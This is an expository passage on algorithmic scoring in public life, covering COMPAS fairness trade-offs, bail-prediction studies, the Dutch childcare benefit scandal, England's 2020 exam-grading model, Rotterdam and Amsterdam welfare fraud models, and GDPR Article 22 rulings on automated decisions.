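- In the first group there are 500 reoffenders. The score flags 60% of them, which is 300. Since only 60% of flags are right, there must be 500 flags in all, and 200 of them fall on people who won't reoffend. There are 500 such people, so the false positive rate is 40%.
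- In the second group there are 300 reoffenders, of whom the score flags 180. That means 300 flags in all, 120 of them wrong. There are 700 people who won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 17%.

The difference arises without anyone deliberately biasing the score. It comes entirely from p/(1 − p), which is 1 for the first group and about 0.43 for the second. The score cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups unless they reoffend at the same rate or the score never wrongly flags anyone.

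Judging by the formula, the different reoffending rates account for most of the gap in Florida, but not all of it. If white defendants had kept their reoffending rate of 39% but had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%. It was actually 23%, compared with 45% for black defendants.

Equalising the false positive rates by lowering the first group's to 17%, while keeping 60% of flags correct, would mean missing 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. A higher threshold for that group would make its flags more reliable, so fewer than 74% would be missed, but courts would then be treating defendants differently because of race, which American law makes very difficult. Many victims of the extra crimes would probably live in the same neighbourhoods as the defendants.

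Northpointe's defence also has a weakness, because p is the share of people police arrested again, not the share who committed another crime. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and a score can predict arrests equally well for both races while overstating how dangerous black defendants are. The reporters also counted rearrests, so their figures can't show whether this happened.

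Which rate matters more depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to jail, the reporters' measure seems more important, since people who would have stayed out of trouble lose their liberty and a much larger share of them are black. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment, a false positive does less harm and Northpointe's measure is probably good enough. Courts used the same score for both purposes.

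Because the reporters published their data, others could check it. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the reporters had applied their two-year limit inconsistently and so kept too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45% to about 36%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, but a smaller share of the flags were correct than either side had thought.

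### Comparing the score with people

Whether a court should stop using COMPAS depends on how well people predict reoffending without it. In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, computer scientists at Dartmouth College, published a comparison in Science Advances. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the Florida data, giving sex, age and criminal history but not race. They recruited 400 people online, gave each 50 descriptions, and asked who would reoffend. The average participant was right about 62% of the time. The majority view of 20 participants on each defendant was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

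The participants made the same kind of unequal errors as COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, their pooled judgments wrongly flagged 37% of those who were black and 27% of those who were white, though nobody had told them anyone's race. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula above.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the study described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those questions measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also complained that the researchers had not tested their results on a separate sample. The first objection is fair, but it makes the company's secrecy harder to defend. A formula that uses only a few facts about a defendant could be printed on one sheet of paper, like a department store's scorecard.

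Dressel and Farid's study is better evidence that COMPAS was a mediocre product than that people are good at predicting crime, and it doesn't overturn Meehl's finding that formulas usually beat experts. Its participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, but judges rarely get that feedback. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, but statistical models did better than people when the researchers withheld the feedback or gave people longer descriptions.

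A well-made model might do much better than judges at deciding bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used records of more than 750,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that. Judges had released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. The researchers estimated that following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. The model could have reduced the share of black and Hispanic people in jail at the same time.

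As with the applicants a store refuses, nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers got around part of this problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. They started with the defendants lenient judges had released, since their later conduct was on record, and had the model choose more of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's choices would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

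A model that jails fewer people has to release some whom judges jailed, and the headline figures also assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. A judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the record, such as what the defendant said in court. The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the model. Real judges would overrule it in some cases, perhaps for the worse. The figures are therefore estimates of what such a model could achieve, but even a quarter of the estimated reduction would have kept thousands of people out of jail.

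### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times the limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder, Steve Wozniak, said his limit was ten times his wife's. According to Hansson, customer service staff could only say that an algorithm was responsible. News outlets around the world picked up the story, and within days the New York State Department of Financial Services was investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits.

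The department published its findings in March 2021. It had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit records had received similar treatment. Many who complained had assumed that a couple who shared their money would get the same limit, but a lender may judge each spouse on their own record. Someone who has only used a card on her husband's account often has less credit history of her own. The department criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

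The complaints justified an inquiry, but they were poor evidence of discrimination. A few couples' surprising credit limits can't show how the bank treated women in general, and only the bank had the data that could. The inquiry examined whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, but did not settle whether it is fair to rely so heavily on credit records that reflect how couples have arranged their accounts. Ruth Cole, the divorced applicant in the 1975 example, lost points for the same reason.

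### What news reports can prove

A single well-documented case can disprove a claim that a system never makes a certain mistake, which is how a handful of subpostmasters could embarrass the Post Office, but it can't show how often the mistake happens. If reporters find 200 families whose benefits a program wrongly stopped, they also need to know how many payments it stopped in total. Two hundred mistakes would be a disaster out of 400 stopped payments, but perhaps tolerable out of 200,000. Reporters usually don't have that total, though the organization using the program usually does. ProPublica could argue about COMPAS's error rates only because the sheriff had supplied everyone's scores, including those of people whose risk the program had predicted correctly.

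Systems that work well also get less attention, even when the public benefit is large. After New York City began using software to choose which buildings to inspect for fire hazards, the share of inspections that led to an order to leave an unsafe home rose from 13% to 70%, according to Columbia Journalism Review. News coverage probably makes automated decisions look worse than they are, but many failures never reach a reporter, so it isn't a reliable guide to how well these systems work. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on newspaper articles and have the same problem. A rise in recorded incidents may only mean that more journalists are looking for them.

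Access to information affects which systems reporters examine. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and a county in a more secretive state might have had better or worse results. Rotterdam and Amsterdam became two of the best-studied users of welfare fraud models partly because they let reporters see so much. A city that refuses all access may escape such attention, which gives cities a bad incentive to withhold information.

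AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* explains why few outlets test algorithms, despite enthusiasm for the work at journalism conferences. A sound test resembles a scientific study and needs people who know statistics and programming, whom newsrooms struggle to hire. A team at Bayerischer Rundfunk gives itself four weeks to find a workable hypothesis and drops the idea if it can't. Christina Elmer, a professor of data journalism who worked on OpenSCHUFA, said such stories often attract fewer readers and subscribers than they deserve, so non-profit newsrooms and grants pay for many of them. The Pulitzer Center, for example, offers up to $20,000 for ten months' work.

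Grants can create conflicts of interest. One of ProPublica's funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed a risk score used in some of the same kinds of decisions as COMPAS. ProPublica disclosed this in the article, and there is no sign that it affected the analysis, but a reader comparing the two products would want to know.

Stories that cost less to produce tend to come from the industry. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2018 Reuters Institute analysis of more than 700 British reports on AI, about 60% of which concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Experiments on a company's software can also help the company. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a reporter for AlgorithmWatch, showed that Google's image recognition mistook a device in a black man's hand for a weapon but did not make the mistake with a white person. The story spread widely, but he has stopped doing such tests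 because he regards them as free quality control for the company. He may undervalue these tests, since people are better off if the company fixes the fault. He worries that a reporter who looks only for faults may never ask whether the organisation should use the system at all.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which dangers the press covers. They collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and used a language model to find and sort the harms the articles described. This left 12,385 articles that mentioned at least one harm. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. In the United States, outlets that a media-rating site classed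 as right-wing paid more attention than others to deliberate misuse, by which they often meant political bias against conservatives. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of their articles and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets, though the two sides tended to mean different things by it.

The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they identified, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. The study therefore provides little information about subscription newspapers, which may well do more of the expensive reporting. The study also leaves out everything published in Dutch or German.

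Across all six countries, the least-covered category was people relying too much on AI or losing control over their own decisions, which appeared in 9.3% of articles. The language model was least accurate on this category, so the exact figure is uncertain. The low ranking is plausible, though, because an official who approves whatever recommendation appears on the screen leaves little for a reporter to find and often doesn't realize there is anything to report.

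## Governments score exam pupils and benefit claimants, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the Dutch tax office began using a program called the risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit, which repays parents part of what they spend on registered daycare and childminders. The program estimated how likely each application was to contain an error, and civil servants checked those with high scores. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, later investigated. The law, the courts and the tax office's staff did at least as much damage as the algorithm, which people often blame for the scandal that followed.

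### How the tax office chose parents to check

The model was self-learning, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as changing how it works from experience, without anyone programming each change. DutchNews (2021), citing Amnesty's research, reported that one of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Foreign parents need lawful residence to qualify for the benefit, but officials could have checked residence directly instead of treating a foreign passport as a sign of error. Staff also kept records of Dutch parents' second nationalities. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the AP said the tax office should have deleted these records.

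The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office had selected parents of foreign descent for checks up to twice as often as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Low income also raised the risk of a check. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000. Poorer families receive more childcare benefit, so their errors cost the state more, but they are the least able to repay overpayments.

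### Why a small mistake could cost a year's benefit

A high score led only to a check. Rules separate from the model then determined how much a parent had to repay.

Suppose a mother's daycare bill is €10,000 a year, of which the benefit covers 90%. She must pay the other €1,000 herself, but she can prove paying only €900 of it. Under a proportionate rule, the tax office would count €9,900 of the bill, award her €8,910 and reclaim €90. In practice, it held that such a parent had not met the conditions, had no right to any benefit that year and had to repay the full €9,000.

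The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019. The AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, described the court's rulings against parents as "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

Officials often made things worse by treating a large debt as a sign of intent or gross negligence and then refusing the parent an affordable payment plan. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they also sometimes stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it, regardless of their individual scores.

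Amnesty International attributes the false accusations to racial profiling in the model, which probably blames the software too much. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. Foreign parents would have faced fewer checks without the nationality input, but any parent who was missing a receipt could still have lost a year's benefit. Under a proportionate repayment rule, the same model would still have discriminated, but far fewer people would have been ruined. In Robodebt, by contrast, the calculation itself produced the false debts.

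### How the affair came out

In May 2019 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that the AP was investigating whether the tax office chose parents by ethnic profile. According to DutchNews (2019), findings by two childcare organisations had prompted the inquiry. A daycare centre in Almere had realised that half its parents had lost the benefit and that almost all of those had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had noticed a tax official keeping records of parents with two nationalities. Like the legal clinics in Michigan, both organisations dealt with many of the people affected.

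In 2020 the same two newsrooms revealed that the tax office had kept secret blacklists for two decades, according to a news article archived by the AI Incident Database. Staff had recorded unproven suspicions alongside credible ones, and people could not find out why they were listed. Being listed also raised a parent's score in the childcare benefit model, so a groundless tip could lead to a check that seemed impartially calculated. The tax office stopped using the model in July 2020, after a critical report by the consultancy KPMG.

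A parliamentary report found grave failings at the end of that year, and in January 2021 the government resigned. An election was due two months later anyway, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after it. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the nationality data. It imposed another fine of €3.7 million over the blacklist, as DutchNews (2022) reported. The ministry paid both fines with public money, which limits their deterrent effect.

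The government promised €30,000 to each parent it accepted as a victim, and more to those who could show greater losses. Working out the larger losses has taken years. BTW Media warns that official forecasts and claims of completion do not prove that every family has received full redress.

A second parliamentary inquiry, led by the MP Michiel van Nispen, examined decades of fraud policy and reported in February 2024. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as officials, and said that MPs and the press had helped create the hype about fraud. It warned that the same thing could happen again, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The AP said that year that "very little has changed" in how agencies used algorithms, as DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports. In May 2026, a commission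 was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Dutch parents received their demands one at a time over several years. In England, hundreds of thousands of pupils received computer-calculated grades on the same morning, and the government abandoned the system four days later.

The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. It asked the exams regulator, Ofqual, for a way to award grades broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator did not simply use the teachers' grades. They would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams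 that decide most university places, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

Ofqual's model used the teachers' ranking of pupils but made little use of their grades, except in small classes. It predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, and assigned those grades in rank order. The following example uses an invented history class of 20.

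| Grade | Share of the school's past pupils | Teachers' grades, by rank | Model's grades, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1 | None |
| A | 10% | 2 to 4 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 30% | 5 to 10 | 3 to 8 |
| C | 35% | 11 to 17 | 9 to 15 |
| D | 20% | 18 to 20 | 16 to 19 |
| E | 0% | None | None |
| U (fail) | 5% | None | 20 |

Eight of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. The top pupil can't have an A* because nobody at the school got one in the past three years. The pupil ranked last fails because one in 20 past pupils failed, although the teachers expected the whole class to pass.

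The model did allow for a class being stronger than earlier ones. For each grade, it calculated

P = c + r × (q − p).

In this formula, c is the share of past pupils who got at least that grade. Based on exam results at 16, the national pattern of results predicts a share of q for this year's class and p for past classes. The factor r is the share of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find, using the lower of this year's figure and the past one. If q is 17%, p is 12% and r is 0.9, the share getting at least an A rises from 10% to 14.5%. That is 2.9 pupils out of 20, so the pupil ranked third would probably get an A as well. Exam boards then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally so that the overall results matched the plan.

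A pupil's earlier results therefore affected how many good grades the class got, but not which pupils got them. A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could do little to raise their grade, since there was no exam to sit.

Ofqual had a serious argument for the model, which was that some schools had graded much more generously than others. Using their grades unchanged would let a pupil at a generous school take a university place from an equally good pupil at a strict one. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, at least 90% of the model's grades were within one grade of the real ones in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a university offer often depends on a single grade, and the test assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly.

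According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About 65% of pupils had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

Independent schools, which charge fees, did better than most. The model could not make reliable predictions for very small classes, so their pupils kept the teachers' generous grades. Such classes accounted for about 8% of A-level entries at independent schools but only 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for pupils aged 16 to 18. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against poorer pupils. Its *Annex Q* (2020) shows that the model reduced richer pupils' results by more at the top grades and poorer pupils' results by more at lower grades.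 The small-class rule was still unfair to a pupil in a class of 30 with an equally generous teacher.

Results came out on 13 August. On 17 August Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, announced that pupils would get the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020). He said Ofqual was "extremely sorry" for the distress and for expecting schools to correct wrong grades through appeals. On 9 August he had defended the method in a newspaper article titled *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year* (2020).

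Pupils could compare the model's grades with what their teachers expected, and every MP had angry constituents with a university place at stake. That helps to explain why the correction took days, while Dutch parents waited years. But the gap in top grades between independent schools and sixth-form colleges was wider under the new grades than under the model. The share of grades at A or above was 17.1 percentage points higher than in 2019 at independent schools and 9.7 points higher at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributes part of this difference to independent schools having more pupils close to the top grades.

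The model had done roughly what ministers had asked for, keeping national results close to those of earlier years, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". The Office for Statistics Regulation found in a review that the developers had "worked with integrity" but that nobody had fully explained the model's limitations to the public, Whittaker reported in Schools Week. Better explanations might have reduced the anger but would not have given pupils a chance to show what they could do.

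### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

Ofqual published its full method, but most welfare agencies do not publish theirs. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to find out how such agencies scored people. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model, which Lighthouse investigated with the magazine WIRED.

Getting access took nearly two years. Rotterdam first released the program's source code, a list of its variables and some evaluations, and eventually the finished model. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data (the records the model had learned from) and sent charts of the data instead. The reporters found the real records, without names, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After consulting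 lawyers and privacy experts, the reporters decided to keep it until they had published.

Rotterdam had built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it since 2017. It used 315 variables to score each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person, and each tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The city referred an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year for investigation. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

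The variables included age, sex, the length of a person's last relationship, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. About 20 concerned language. One recorded which of 265 languages a person spoke. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, yet the model gave them high scores more often than it did other people.

The training data was poor. Age was by far the most important variable, and the model treated youth as a sign of risk, but the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those the city investigated at random. The label also did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes.

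The reporters compared how the model scored different groups in the data. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the records, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely to be among the top scorers. The same test for language showed that people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be there as people with good Dutch. Parents were 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data as a whole, but changing only parenthood gave a ratio of 1.09, so most of that gap came from other characteristics parents tend to share. Effects could also add up. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

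These tests show that the model treated people differently, but not that it was wrong more often about some groups than others. The city withheld the outcomes of individual investigations, so the reporters could not calculate separate error rates for men and women, or for migrants and others, the way ProPublica had for black and white defendants. Even so, it is hard to justify investigating someone more readily because she speaks poor Dutch, which depends heavily on where she comes from and has little to do with her honesty.

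The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a broken rule in 21 cases out of 100, the model would find one in about 32, so roughly two-thirds of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since a 50% improvement could be useful for a quick check of documents, but it is a weak reason to search someone's laundry.

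Press accounts sometimes made the model sound worse than it was. Feathers (2023) wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam used it to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but Lighthouse's figures suggest a few thousand investigations over four years. Couts and Mehrotra report in *How to Investigate an Algorithm* that several people the reporters interviewed had suffered badly from an investigation and then cleared their names.

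Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data might produce biased results. The city told Lighthouse that it accepted the findings and that its own tests had shown similar bias, which it had failed to remove despite changing the variables four times. It defended the aim of finding changes in people's circumstances before they built up a large debt. The program's code contained a check for bias against women, the young and some districts, but the city confirmed that it had never used the check.

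### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In January 2023 Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for documents about a similar project and, to its surprise, got them straight away. The city was proud of the project. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes a council determined to avoid the secrecy and discrimination of earlier Dutch systems. Its model, Smart Check, would screen new welfare applications and pick out those that needed investigating. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more invalid applications among them, and it hoped the model would be less biased than its caseworkers.

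Smart Check used 15 variables, none of which recorded an applicant's sex, nationality or ethnic background. Staff could inspect how the model calculated a score, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, according to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

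The methodology accompanying Lighthouse Reports' 2025 investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Of those who needed no investigation, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
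| Of all applicants, share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model did not use nationality, but it still treated nationalities differently because other variables were associated with nationality. As with COMPAS, each side of the argument could cite a figure in its support. Flags were more likely to be right for non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The city chose to equalise the figures in the last row, so that no group would face more than its share of needless investigations.

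The city did this by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to past applicants with non-Western nationalities who had needed investigation and more weight to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western nationalities. On the test applications, non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. After the reweighting there was hardly any difference, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

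From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find something wrong. In late November the city announced it was ending the project.

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias, but some of the change may have been chance, since the evidence covers only three months of applications. Because of privacy law, the city had to run Lighthouse's tests itself. It could not reproduce all its earlier figures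 exactly.

Some critics had opposed Smart Check before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, who runs the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally for almost two years. He was shocked to hear that the city planned to score every applicant, according to Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*. The English version of their article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that Paul de Koning, who worked on the project, saw it as a step towards fairer and more open welfare. De Zwart thought it threatened claimants' rights and that no technical adjustment could fix this.

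De Zwart's objection would have applied even if the pilot had gone well, because an accurate model would still have treated everyone who asked for help as a possible suspect. But caseworkers were already screening every application, and their earlier checks had wrongly picked out women more often than men, which ending Smart Check did not change. The city's effort did at least reveal this bias, which the city might otherwise never have measured.

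### Denmark, Sweden and France

Welfare scoring continues in Denmark. Some pensions and childcare payments there are higher for single people, and the benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses a model called Really Single to look for claimants who may secretly have partners. In *Coded Injustice* (2024), a study of the agency's fraud models, Amnesty International argues that Really Single puts people in unusual households, such as married couples who live apart because of a disability, at risk of investigation. Another model, Model Abroad, prioritises people with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area for investigation. One claimant told researchers that living under suspicion was like "sitting at the end of the gun", GIJN reports.

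The agency replied that using citizenship in its models was not processing sensitive personal data. This answer is narrow because a model can discriminate by citizenship whether or not the law classes citizenship as sensitive. However, Amnesty's criticism is about whom the models flag, and does not show how often they are wrong.

The evidence of errors is better in Sweden. In 2024 Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the Social Insurance Agency's fraud model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. Amnesty called for the agency to stop using it. David Nolan, an Amnesty researcher, told Computer Weekly that the authorities' "opaque response" had prevented Amnesty from understanding how the system worked. Agencies often say that publishing such details would help cheats. That may be true of the exact scoring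 rules, but it is a poor reason to withhold error rates.

Amnesty International says that in October 2024 it and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop CNAF, the agency that pays family and housing benefits, from scoring claimants. CNAF told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias.

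## Legal rights against automated decisions in Europe, Britain and Australia, 2018 to 2026

People in the EU who want to know how an agency or company scored them rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which took effect in May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that computers make alone. Unlike the 1995 directive it replaced, the GDPR applies directly in every member state. A company that breaks Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Uber's €825 million fine to Article 22.

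An invented loan refusal shows how useful these rights are. Daniel Weiss applies online for €8,000 to buy a used car. A credit agency gives the bank his score, which is 560. The bank's program refuses everyone below 600, so it refuses Daniel within seconds. He doesn't know that the agency took 50 points off for an unpaid phone bill of €90, or that the bill belongs to the previous tenant of his flat, who has the same surname.

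### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing. The bank's refusal meets both conditions, because it was a decision about Daniel and nobody at the bank looked at his application. It would still have met them if an employee had approved the refusal without reviewing it.

The decision must also have a legal effect, such as ending a benefit, or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A decision about which shoe advert to show someone would not normally qualify.

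A decision that meets all these conditions is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies.

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Daniel's bank would probably rely on the contract exception. It might argue that it receives thousands of applications a week and that customers expect an answer at once. A landlord choosing between three tenants would find it much harder to show that the decision had to be automated. Consent is a weaker basis because it must be freely given, and Daniel's isn't if the bank offers no other way to apply. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

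Where a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The company normally has a month to respond. But Article 22 doesn't say how the reviewer should decide, and a reviewer who sees only Daniel's score of 560 will probably refuse him again.

### When the score is the decision

Daniel's bank can't tell him how the agency arrived at 560. The agency can, but it might reply that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The German credit agency Schufa argued this against a person whom a lender had turned down over a poor score. It disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights secret. The person complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse and, when it declined to act, went to court.

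In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The court thought that the argument made by Schufa, the credit agency, would leave a gap in people's protection, because the duty to explain would fall on the bank, which didn't have the information the agency held. Barczentewicz (2026) notes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the ruling also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle. A company can therefore break it even if nobody objects.

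The court did not define "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low, and Daniel's bank, which refuses everyone who scores below 600, is an equally clear example. But many lenders combine a score with income and existing debts, and a refused applicant can't see how much the score counted. A lender could reduce the agency's legal risk by saying that the score is only one factor among several, whether or not that makes any difference to the people it refuses.

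An agency that does make the decision needs one of the three exceptions, but it usually has no contract with the person it scores. The contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller" (an organisation that decides how to use personal data), so the agency may be able to rely on the person's loan contract with the bank, though the ruling left this open.

### What counts as an explanation

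The GDPR also lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. If the organisation has made an automated decision about them, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated the customer as a poor risk. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to their data to produce the rating. A mathematical formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not understand either.

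The court suggested that an organisation might explain how far different data would have changed the result. For Daniel, the agency could say that without the unpaid phone bill his score would have been 610, above the bank's threshold. He would see at once that the bill was not his. He might have learned nearly as much from the old American letter listing a scorecard's main reasons, but a list of reasons doesn't show whether correcting one of them would have changed the result.

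Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. National law can't bypass this step by exempting all trade secrets. This seems a fair compromise, though the process may take years, which is too long to help Daniel, who wants a car now.

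If a bank employee has properly considered an application, the applicant may have no right to this explanation, because it is guaranteed only for decisions covered by Article 22. The word "solely" in Article 22 therefore affects what a person can find out as well as whether the decision is lawful.

### The dispute over rewriting Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Commission's version of Article 22 appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). That version replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applied. It also let a company rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise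 than by solely automated means".

The first change has a limited effect, because forbidding something except in three cases permits the same things as allowing it only in those cases. Courts do tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, though, and might read conditions on a permission more generously. The addition about contracts is more important. Daniel's bank could always hire people to read applications, so on the strictest reading of "necessary" it could never refuse a loan automatically under the contract exception, and the exception would have almost no use.

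The Commission wanted to remove this doubt. Its explanatory text said that companies should be able to automate a decision even if a person could make it, but that they should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The Commission estimated that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Barczentewicz, writing about the International Center for Law & Economics' comments to the Commission, called the point about contracts the most useful clarification in the new Article 22. He thinks data protection regulators have read the GDPR too broadly and that legislators should settle such questions. Business groups were more concerned with the package as a whole. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its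 promise* (2026), an industry appeal, told governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for a quick deal.

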